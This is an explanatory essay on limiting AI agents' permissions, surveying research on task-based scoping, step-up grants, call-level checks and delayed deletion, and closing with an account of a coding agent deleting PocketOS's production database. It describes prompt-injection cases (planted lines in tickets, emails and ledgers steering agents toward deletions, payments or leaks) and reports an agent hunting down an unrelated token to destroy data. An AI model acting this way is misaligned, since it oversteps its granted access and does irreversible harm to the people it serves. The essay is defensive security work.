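A fixed role is the simplest option because somebody writes it once. But it has to cover every task in the job, so most of its permissions go unused on any given day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of the permissions they held.

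### Predicting permissions from the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much predicting a task's permissions adds to fixed roles. The test used 600 task prompts for an invented company with six departments. A language model labelled each prompt with the fewest permissions the task needs, chosen from a list of 15 that includes reading a database and sending an email outside the company. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's.

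Noyan weighted the permissions by risk. Four high-risk permissions count three points each, eight medium-risk ones count two, and three low-risk ones count one, so an agent with all 15 has a score of 31.

The predictor was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the prompts, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100. For each permission it produces a probability that the task needs it, and the system grants the permission if the probability is above a threshold. The threshold is higher for riskier permissions. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, which got six examples and no further training. With the same thresholds (0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for high, medium and low risk), they made opposite errors:

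| Measure | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one over-grant | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks with at least one under-grant | 21% | 11% |
| Average risk points over-granted per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, calculated for each permission and then averaged. The two models had almost equal F1 scores, 0.881 and 0.886. F1 combines precision with the share of needed permissions that were granted. A company could therefore run the small model on its own machines and avoid sending task descriptions to an outside provider, but about twice as many of its tasks would lack a permission they needed than with the other model.

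Before the experiment, Noyan decided that such a system should be used to block requests only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and precision was at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six threshold settings. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Claude Haiku's best precision was 0.895.

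### What the 84.4% counts

Noyan's main result compares each method with an agent that has all 15 permissions. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk points. Adding the classifier, at thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, raised this to 84.4%. But 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

The two figures are connected, because the measure counts every permission that the system removes, including needed ones. Suppose a task needs one high-risk permission and one medium-risk permission, worth five points together. A perfect grant removes the other 26 points:

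*26 ÷ 31 = 83.9%*

| Grant | Points removed | Score | Can the task finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the two permissions | 26 | 83.9% | Yes |
| Those two and another medium-risk one | 24 | 77.4% | Yes |
| Only the medium-risk one | 29 | 93.5% | No |
| Nothing | 31 | 100% | No |

The third grant scores higher than the perfect one even though it leaves the agent unable to do its job. This happened in the experiment too. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the last 0.2 points came from two tasks where the role limit removed a permission the task needed.

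Noyan's other figures suggest a fairer comparison. The classifier left an average of 4.89 points per task, of which 0.53 were over-grants. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 points on average, and a perfect classifier would have removed at most about 86%. By this measure the classifier has almost no room for improvement, even though about a fifth of its grants were incomplete.

The starting point is also too permissive, since few companies would give a finance agent every permission that the engineers have. The classifier removed 78.3% of the points that remained under the role limits alone, which are closer to normal practice. That is still a large reduction, and it supports Noyan's main claim that the task is a much better guide to permissions than the department.

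It is unclear how far the result carries over to a real company. The prompts are synthetic, one person ran the study, and the training and test prompts came from the same six departments. No live agent carried out the tasks. An agent might have finished some of the 23% another way, or needed permissions that the labels don't include.

### Rules against dangerous combinations

Some permissions are much riskier together. An agent that can read a private database and also send web requests can copy the data to an outsider. Noyan therefore added three rules that remove one permission from such a pair:

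- An agent that can read databases loses web requests, except in Data and Analytics.
- An agent that can read databases loses external email, except in four departments whose work requires both.
- An agent that can read uploaded files loses web requests in every department.

The rules had no effect when applied to the classifier's output, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tried the two database rules without their exceptions. They removed permissions in seven of the 100 test tasks, and six of those tasks needed the permissions they lost.

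Noyan then removed the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it, and applied the rules to the role limits alone. The rules reduced the risk points by 11.5% in Engineering and Security and by 13.6% in Data and Analytics, and had no effect in the other three departments. But they blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics.

Most of the 57 tasks that the rules blocked weren't dangerous, because 56 of them didn't use both permissions in the pair. For instance, every department's role included reading uploaded files, so the third rule took web requests away from analysts' agents that had no uploaded file to read. Noyan suggests applying the rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but didn't test that version. As tested, the rules are too crude to replace a classifier that has failed.

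### When an outsider writes the description

A classifier bases the permissions on the task description, so anyone who can influence the description can influence the permissions. Suppose a customer files the ticket about the staging database and adds that the approved repair begins with deleting the production copy. The classifier may predict that the task needs `db:production:delete`, and the agent would then start work with a token that permits the deletion.

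This is worse than the same sentence in a database log because the ticket arrives before the proxy issues the agent's token and can widen the token itself. The agent reads the log only afterward. Noyan accepts that the classifier would over-grant on such a description, but the study doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, because all 600 prompts describe legitimate tasks. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about PAuth, a system that derives permissions from natural-language instructions.

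One defence is to predict what a task needs early. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that fixes the limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. This prevents instructions that the agent finds later from influencing the limit, but not those already in the request. A company also has to control whose text can influence the limit. Conseca, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, derives its policies only from context that somebody has designated as trusted. In the running example, the classifier could read the part of the ticket that Priya wrote and ignore the customer's message. That would fail if she pasted the customer's text into her own, so the company still needs the role limit as an outer boundary.

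### Working back from the plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the agent's plan to decide which permissions a task needs. The agent lists the calls it intends to make, and the system finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits them. It asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. The system keeps the user's real credentials and checks each call before attaching them.

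Finding the smallest set is harder than picking the narrowest scope for each call, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods work under scopes from more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem:

*choose the set of scopes with the lowest total cost, such that every call in the plan is permitted by at least one of them*

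The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Suppose the database service offered only these three scopes, and the agent planned to snapshot the staging database and then restart it:

| Scope | Pairs it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `restarter` | Restart and read staging | 2 |
| `archiver` | Snapshot staging, read development | 2 |
| `maintainer` | Restart, snapshot and write staging | 3 |

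Choosing the narrowest scope for each call results in `restarter` and `archiver`, which have a total cost of four. The solver would choose `maintainer`, which has a lower cost of three.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. They also gave five language models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked for the smallest sufficient set. The three proprietary models matched the answer from MiniScope's solver in 70 to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20 to 34%. GPT-5 came closest, and on average its scopes permitted 3 to 12% more methods than the solver's. The solver and its checks added 1 to 6% to the running time, while asking a language model took far longer and cost an extra $0.063 for a request involving several services.

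This comparison used the solver's answer as the standard, so no other method could score higher than MiniScope. The results show that language models from 2025 were unreliable at this calculation, and that ordinary software can do it faster and more cheaply.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than their listed actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 methods when it needed only 32, and could change and delete messages even though the interface described it as read-only. The findings are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

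MiniScope's main weakness is that it finds the least access the plan needs, which may be more than the task needs. If Priya's agent decides to repair staging by deleting and recreating it, the solver will correctly report that the plan requires deletion. Agents often choose more powerful tools than necessary. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite ToolPrivBench, a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would do. Six of the 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of the scenarios.

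The user therefore has to notice when a plan is wrong. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope requests the user's permission to send and delete. A careful user would refuse. But if the planted text only changed the recipient of the reply, MiniScope wouldn't request any further permission, because the user would already have permitted sending.

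### When there is no smallest grant

The solver's choice in the table above is debatable. With `maintainer`, the agent can write to staging, which the plan doesn't require, while with the other two scopes it can read staging and development instead. Neither grant contains the other, so which is smaller depends on whether the company is more worried about damage or disclosure.

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has no single smallest grant. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, this was true of 30 to 33% of tasks. On Google's services, it was true of 3.2% of tasks built around one type of resource. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates for real work may differ.

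One of Xu's examples is reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The scope `bigquery` permits 286 methods across ten services, including some that write data. The scope `cloud-platform.read-only` permits 565 methods across 27 services. A solver that minimizes only the number of permitted methods would choose `bigquery` and grant write access for a task that just reads.

Microsoft rates its permissions from one to four, but Xu found that the ratings often don't help in choosing between permissions that are each sufficient for a task. For example, either of two permissions is enough to create consent grants, and both have the top rating, but one reaches 355 endpoints (individual API operations) and the other only 11.

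Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That might work for a permanent role, but it would add a difficult question to every routine approval. MiniScope can use other cost models, so a company could instead decide once how much worse a write is than a read and put that into the solver.

### Starting small

Step-up requests remove most of the need to predict which permissions a task will require. The agent starts with a few low-risk permissions, such as reading the status of the staging database. When it tries to restart the database, the service rejects the call with an error that identifies the missing scope, and the agent's client requests that scope.

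When a server refuses a call under the Model Context Protocol, it can name only the scope that call needs, add related scopes that tasks commonly use together, or also include scopes it expects the client to need soon. The protocol recommends the middle option, to reduce the number of requests. For the restart, that might add `db:staging:snapshot`, which would save a request for an agent that takes a snapshot first but give unneeded access to one that doesn't.

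The service can identify which permission a call needs, but not whether the task needs the call. If a planted log line leads the agent to try deleting the production database, the service will report `db:production:delete` as the missing scope. The policy engine still has to compare that scope with the task ceiling, or a person has to refuse it. Step-up is useful because it delays this decision until the agent has a specific need.

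The protocol's step-up process also doesn't confirm that a person is present, because it deals only with scopes, according to WorkOS, which sells login software. An agent that received `admin:write` three hours ago can delete a production database without triggering a step-up request. The process also requires support from the client. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the Cursor coding tool reported having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add one scope.

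A client can also keep the scopes it gains through step-up after it has stopped using them. *CreepScope* (2026) treats these unused permissions as a separate kind of exposure. Even if every call in a session was legitimate, the agent can end the session with far more access than its current step requires.

### A budget for extra permissions

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a form of step-up that limits how long an agent can keep extra permissions. An agent starts with a small baseline set and can temporarily add more, within a limit that its owner sets. Each added permission expires, and uses up points from a budget for as long as the agent holds it. If the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

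Riskier permissions cost more and expire sooner. In their example, reading has a weight of one, writing three and administering nine, so an agent can borrow a read permission for up to 60 minutes but a write permission for only 20. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, private data and a way to send information out or change something:

*cost per minute = multiplier × sum of (repeat factor × weight)*

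The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has involved one of the three elements and 3 when it has involved two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget. It still counts an element after the agent gives up the permission, because private data stays in the agent's context. The repeat factor starts at one and grows with frequent requests.

For example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code costs 1.5 points a minute. Adding write access brings in the second element and would raise the cost to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, or about 14 with the repeat factor. The agent reads for six minutes, holds both permissions for another six, and gives them up:

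*6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 points*

Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 points and left write access open more than three times as long.

In a second example, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, until the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The system blocks it from publishing anything, because that would complete the forbidden combination. The owner then sees a single request for access to 22 more repositories, during a task that was only supposed to summarise comments. That is easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

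These numbers come from a short simulation with settings that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose to make the behaviour visible, so they aren't evidence that the system works. Even with the budget, the agent in the attack example had access to each private repository for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read it. Only the ban on the combination prevented the leak. That ban would also stop legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception.

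The budget is also meant to make the agent choose smaller permissions, which works only if the agent responds to costs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this on eight models in the ToolPrivBench scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from one to ten, but enforced nothing. In each scenario, the first call to each less powerful tool failed with a temporary error.

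The privilege notes reduced, by up to 19.3 percentage points, the share of scenarios in which a model used a powerful tool too early. Notes about response times in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the privilege information. But with most models, the notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until each less powerful one had failed once. The notes worked better with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the two together raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That still leaves almost half the tasks, so the notes can't replace a limit that the proxy enforces.

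### Broken work and tired approvers

Narrow grants have a drawback that the attack figures don't show. If a company's agents carried out 1,000 tasks a day and 23% lacked a permission, as in Noyan's test, somebody would have to handle 230 requests a day. People who answer that many prompts may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless, but someone who approves almost everything is a weak defence against the occasional harmful request.

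Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests from several kinds of user, with no real people taking part. MiniScope needed a confirmation for 18 to 60% of the requests. A simulated user who followed security advice had to confirm a quarter as many requests as they would have if every method needed its own permission. Fewer confirmations were needed because each approval granted a broader permission, covering a whole group of methods.

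If an agent has too few permissions for a task, step-up authorization lets it request more, so the task pauses instead of failing. This only works if the client supports step-up and someone is available to respond. Otherwise, the owner has to settle the agent's permissions in advance or accept that some tasks will wait.

Finer permissions can reduce over-grants and under-grants at once. Noyan found that permission to read databases accounted for a third of the weighted over-grants, because it covered harmless and sensitive data alike. Splitting it by sensitivity would let the classifier grant access to harmless data freely. Noyan also simulated replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks with an under-grant fell from 21% to 18%. But finer permissions produce more prompts if a person has to approve each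 one, which is why Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions coarse.

The policy engine can also approve low-risk requests automatically, as Hartman's design does, and send only the rest to a person. In Noyan's example, this would resolve at most about a quarter of the missing permissions, because the under-grants were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions and only three of the 15 permissions are in the lowest risk group. To resolve more, a company has to approve some medium-risk requests automatically too, perhaps for tasks that have needed them many times before. It also can't assume that reading is low-risk. Noyan puts database reading in the highest risk group, since a single read can expose customer data.

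The objection is therefore serious for a classifier that blocks tasks on its own, but much less so for one that supplies a first guess. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should count false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Neither Noyan nor Zhu and colleagues measured these with people and live agents doing real work, so nobody can yet calculate how many requests a company should expect.

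For routine work, a company may not need a classifier. Somebody who knows the databases can write the ceiling for a staging restart once, and the proxy can use it for every ticket of that type. For less common tasks, the agent can start with a predicted grant inside the role limit and request more if needed. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest that the owner review the log of these requests and consider adding permissions that tasks repeatedly need and removing those that no task has used. Each addition may look reasonable by itself, so the owner should also check the whole list from time to time to keep it from gradually becoming as broad as the role it was meant to narrow.

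## Checking each action after the token is issued

An agent whose token passes every check described so far can still make the wrong payment. Auth0, which sells login and authorisation software, gives an example in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026). A support agent's job is to issue small goodwill refunds, but it is given `billing:write` because that is the only billing scope available. A user asks for a full refund of a $10,000 order, and the agent pays it. The token is genuine, unexpired and as narrow as the service allows. It would also let the agent change any customer's payment method or cancel any subscription.

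The database example has the same gap. A token for `db:staging:write` lets an agent correct one row, but also overwrite every row in the database.

### Limits on amounts and totals

One remedy is to check the arguments of each call. Auth0 shows how to do this in OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation engine that its staff created. The company stores a $50 limit for the agent, and the program that runs the agent's calls supplies the amount of each refund. OpenFGA refuses a $75 refund. If the request also contains a limit, OpenFGA uses the stored one, so the agent can't raise its own limit.

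A limit on each refund still leaves two problems, which the table shows for an agent that should refund $40 to one customer.

| Request | `billing:write` alone | With a limit of $50 per refund | With a further limit of $500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to the right customer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $10,000 to the right customer | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| $40 to another customer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
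| 200 refunds of $50 | Allowed | Allowed | Only the first 10 allowed |

OpenFGA can also catch some actions on the wrong customer's order by requiring that the order belong to a customer with an active ticket assigned to the agent. This check still permits a mix-up between two customers who both have such tickets.

Enforcing a limit on a daily total requires a record that every agent shares. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that each stay within a limit of one item but together buy two. Two refund agents could overspend in the same way if both checked the remaining budget at the same moment. To prevent this, the system has to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

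Retries cause a similar problem. If a refund request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the customer has been paid. A service can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent may split the refund or change the amount when it retries, which makes the new requests look unrelated. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the money as possibly spent until the service confirms what happened.

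Limits on totals don't apply to some harmful sequences, such as reading a customer's records and then emailing them to a stranger. Rules against combinations of permissions can prevent these sequences, but only if somebody has listed the combination. In a test of *Bounded Agents* (2026), which enforces such rules, four of the failures (22%) came from a pair missing from the policy.

### Putting the amount into the grant

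OAuth has an extension that puts the details of an action into the grant itself. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, define a parameter called `authorization_details`. It lets a client ask for something as specific as a transfer of 45 euros to Merchant A, in Lodderstedt and colleagues' example. A request for one refund could contain this:

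```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type":     "refund",
  "order":    "12345",
  "customer": "Jane Doe",
  "amount":   { "currency": "USD", "value": "40.00" }
}]
```

The authorisation server can show these details to the person approving the refund, who would otherwise see only a request for access to billing. According to a late draft of the standard (IETF, 2022), the authorisation server and the service enforce the person's consent together. The billing service therefore has to compare the $40 in the grant with the amount in the agent's request.

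The details of a permission have no effect unless each action is checked against them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy records this permission correctly, but the system then issues a general token for sending mail. The mail service validates the token, and the agent can send anything to anyone.

Each service defines its own types of authorization detail. Zehavi (2026) points out in a draft extension, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, that the standard gives clients no way to look up what a type contains. Client and service have to agree on it beforehand, which is difficult for an agent that connects to unfamiliar services.

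The values also have to be known when the client makes the request. If the refund should be a quarter of the order's price, somebody has to look up the price before requesting the grant.

### Deriving the permitted calls from the task

PAuth, a research system from March 2026, removes that requirement by working out the permitted calls from the user's instruction. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each service does this independently, without trusting the agent.

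Suppose the instruction is "refund a quarter of order 12345 to the customer who placed it". The shop's server has the order, and a separate billing service makes the payment. The user signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and both services receive a copy. At the billing service, a language model translates the instruction into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then discards everything that doesn't affect the billing service's own call. What remains is the natural-language slice, or NL slice, which could look like this:

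```
let order = Shop.getOrder("12345")
Billing.refund(order.customer, order.total / 4)
```

The agent can now choose how to carry out the task. When it requests the order, the shop returns the customer's name and the total, $200, in an envelope, which is a signed record that links the values to the call that produced them. The agent sends the envelope with its refund request. The billing service verifies the shop's signature, divides 200 by four, and accepts a refund of exactly $50 to that customer. If the agent asks for $51 or names someone else, the service asks the user whether to proceed. The agent can't forge an envelope because it doesn't have the shop's signing key.

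Only the translation uses a language model. If the resulting program breaks the restricted grammar, the service retries up to twice and authorises nothing if those retries also fail.

Sharma and colleagues evaluated PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment in which agents use simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They also created 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify, such as calls that changed the recipient, used a different tool or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning that the service asks the user.

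With their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a value or referred to one stored elsewhere. For example, one asked to update the rent without stating the new amount. After Sharma and colleagues added these values to the tasks, all 100 ran without a question. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and every service involved has to do its own translation. In return, the user approves one instruction instead of each call, and 44 of the tasks needed at least three.

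The service compares exact values, so it blocks any changed amount or recipient as long as the translation is right. The perfect blocking score therefore mainly reflects accurate translation, which the rewritten tasks made easy. Four language models correctly translated every task they were given, though three of them saw only part of the set. It is unknown how often they would misread the longer and vaguer requests of real users. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would usually block a legitimate call, which is inconvenient but safe.

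PAuth also can't predict text that the agent has to write. An apology email to the customer wouldn't match any slice, so the user would have to approve it. Each service also receives the whole instruction, so if the instruction mentions why Jane Doe returned her order, the billing service gets that information too.

### What scopes can't express

Sharma and colleagues conclude that OAuth scopes, however fine-grained, are unsuitable for describing a task. A scope names an action, such as a refund, but a task also determines values such as the customer and amount. A service could define a separate scope for each customer and price band, but with 1,000 customers and 50 bands it would need 50,000 scopes for refunds alone. Even then, no scope could express "a quarter of the order", because the amount depends on another service's response. Rich Authorization Requests can carry exact values, but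 each call in a long task would need its own request.

This is a good argument against relying on scopes alone, but a scope doesn't have to describe the task to be useful. If the billing service's language model misreads an instruction, a token without permission to cancel subscriptions still prevents a cancellation. The service can check the scope without using a language model or seeing the instruction. Sharma and colleagues treat general limits, such as a cap of $500 per payment, as a separate layer that can operate alongside PAuth. Auth0 says that scopes can work well if a company keeps them strict and checks each call.

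The refund agent's scope is also broader than it has to be. If the provider split `billing:write` into separate scopes for refunds, payment methods and subscriptions, the agent could be given only the first. It would lose access to payment methods and subscriptions, which it never needs, and nobody would have to list refund amounts.

### Measuring rules on tool calls

Progent checks calls against written rules without any change to the services. It runs between the agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For the refund agent, a rule could be:

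```
allow refund when { order == "12345" and amount <= 50 }
```

Like Cedar, Progent gives forbidding rules priority over allowing rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, the agent receives an error message and can try another way to finish the task.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's instruction and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules permit only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow both. A solver compares the new rules with the old ones and finds that they permit more, so Progent asks for approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. This change only narrows the rules, so it takes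 effect automatically. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

The latest version of the paper reports tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo and on ASB, another set of simulated attacks. Without Progent, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 39.9% of the AgentDojo cases and 70.3% of the ASB cases. With Progent, the rates were 1.0% and 3.9%. The tests approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

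Shi and colleagues say that Progent kept the agent useful, and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, quote the figures from the second version: the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent themselves on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a smaller open model as both the agent and the author of the rules. The result was considerably worse:

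| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, all four AgentDojo areas | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking only | 46.5% | 5.6% | 79.2% | 62.5% |

Yu and colleagues work for a company and compared Progent with their own system, NOMOS. They used only 16 banking tasks, so the drop in completed tasks could plausibly be from 4 to 31 percentage points. But their explanation of the remaining attacks is convincing. They all occurred in four tasks where the user didn't name the recipient's account, such as a request to pay a bill from a file. Rules derived from such a request can't specify the account, so they allow a planted account number.

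NOMOS takes its rules from the company's written policy instead. One rule permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. This rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of the legitimate bill, because the bill's account number appeared only in the file. NOMOS completed 70.8% of the tasks. In eight of 288 attack runs, the agent sent the injected payment to a known recipient instead, which the policy allows.

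Such checks may appear to help less with newer models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a similar list of known recipients on 20 banking cases. Without any defence, two models from 2026 had an attack success rate of zero. They still made seven calls directed at the attacker, and the check blocked all seven. Twenty cases of one kind of attack are too few to show that a company could do without the check.

Checking actions took two milliseconds per task in an earlier version of the Progent paper, but writing and updating the rules raised the average time per task from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within what the task needs. If an agent may book any hotel in Paris, a planted review can still steer it to the attacker's hotel.

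### Permissions that shrink during a task

In August 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published a design in which an agent loses permissions once it has read sensitive data. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* presents the design as a proposal with a reference architecture, but describes no running system and reports no measurements. Some parts, such as token exchange and tokens tied to a key, are already standardized, but the mechanism that removes permissions is not.

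Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. Before the task starts, the company lists the events that trigger it and the permissions each event removes. The removal applies to the whole task, including any sub-agents, and nobody can restore the permissions until a new task begins.

His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's nightly report with two of the company's ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. The agent is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, holds it back from the model. The system then removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk, and the model receives the report only after every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change.

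One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent could have opened a support case at the start of the task, but the harness now blocks this, and the network blocks a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary, but the summary has a fixed format of status and totals with no free text, so the agent can't use it to leak the account history.

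The design causes some delay because a single missing confirmation blocks the data. It also prevents legitimate work. If the agent finds a real discrepancy in the ledgers, it can't ask the support desk about it, so somebody has to authorise a new task. Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls or through a summary format that is too loose.

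### Approving one named action

For the most important refunds, a company can require a person to approve the exact action. Auth0's version combines Rich Authorization Requests with CIBA, a standard for requesting approval on a separate device. When a refund exceeds the agent's limit, the approver gets a notification on their phone and sees the specific request, such as a $2,000 refund to Jane Doe for order 12345. If they agree, the agent gets a token for that refund alone, and if they decline or don't answer, it gets no token. The approver has to be someone other than the customer who asked for the refund.

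The approval protects the company only if the service carries out the same action the person saw. A DPoP proof, which ties a token to a key, doesn't cover the body of a request, where the amount usually is. In Silverlock's design, the system therefore locks the complete request before checking it, then executes that same request.

An approval can also be out of date by the time the action happens. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's limit shrinks. Shajari proposes giving each set of limits a version number and rejecting any order approved under an old version, but he tested this only with simulated trades. Immediately before paying a refund, the billing service could check that a colleague hasn't already refunded the order.

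Each approval takes somebody's time and delays the customer. If 30 refunds a day exceed the limit and each takes two minutes to check, the checks take an hour a day. Raising the limit saves time but lets larger mistakes through. Auth0 suggests letting the agent issue a $5 refund on its own but requiring approval for a $2,000 refund, for accounts flagged for fraud, and for any destructive action.

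### Delaying a deletion

A service can also make a harmful action reversible. With delayed deletion, it responds to a request to delete a database by taking the database offline but keeping the data for a set period, such as seven days. During that time, a person can cancel the deletion and restore the database. This works even if every earlier check has failed, because the service doesn't have to detect that the request was a mistake.

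A waiting period also closes a gap in revocation. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The company can cancel that request during the waiting period.

The agent's token must not permit it to shorten or skip the delay before a deletion becomes permanent, because an attacker could plant an instruction to do either. The same delay should apply to backups. The service should also notify a person directly, so that someone learns of the deletion in time to reverse it without relying on the agent's report.

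The main drawback of delaying deletion is the extra storage it requires. If a test agent creates and deletes 50 databases of 10 gigabytes each day, a seven-day delay keeps 3,500 gigabytes of unwanted data. A company could set a shorter delay for databases whose names begin with `scratch-`. Delay is also a problem when data is deleted to protect someone's privacy.

If a service delays permanent deletion, a database the agent deletes is unavailable only until somebody restores it. The delay doesn't help if the agent overwrites the rows instead, unless the service also keeps earlier versions. A service could delay large refunds in a similar way, but customer data can't be recalled once a stranger has it.

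### Requests that avoid the check

A check covers only the requests that pass through it. If the refund agent can run shell commands, it may be able to contact the billing service directly, where a rule on its refund tool would not apply. Network controls can block that connection, but if they allow it, they usually can't read the refund amount because the traffic is encrypted. Silverlock limits his guarantees to the paths that the harness and network control, and his activity log can miss actions taken by other paths. PAuth likewise protects only the services that install it.

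Auth0 therefore recommends that each service enforce its own rules, whatever the agent's software has already checked. At PocketOS, a check on the company's own tools would have missed a request sent straight to Railway using the token stored on disk. A safeguard inside Railway's interface would have applied to that request. After the incident, Railway changed how it handles deletions.

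## Deleted production databases

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS hit a credential error during a routine staging task and deleted the company's production database while trying to fix it. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent decided to delete a volume, the disk on which Railway stores a database, and searched for a token that would let it. It found PocketOS's token for managing web domains in a file unrelated to the task.

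The agent sent Railway one request, with the token in the header and this instruction in the body:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups, because Railway keeps a volume's backups in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

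The incident happened on 24 April, since Crane's post describes 23 April as the day before it. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date.

### What rests on Crane's word

Railway confirms the last part of this story. Abdelwahab writes that the token was on the user's machine, covered the whole account, and was used to delete a production volume through the API. Railway could check the token type and the API call in its own records. It could not check the agent's session, so the staging task, the credential error, the search and the unrelated file rest on Crane's report.

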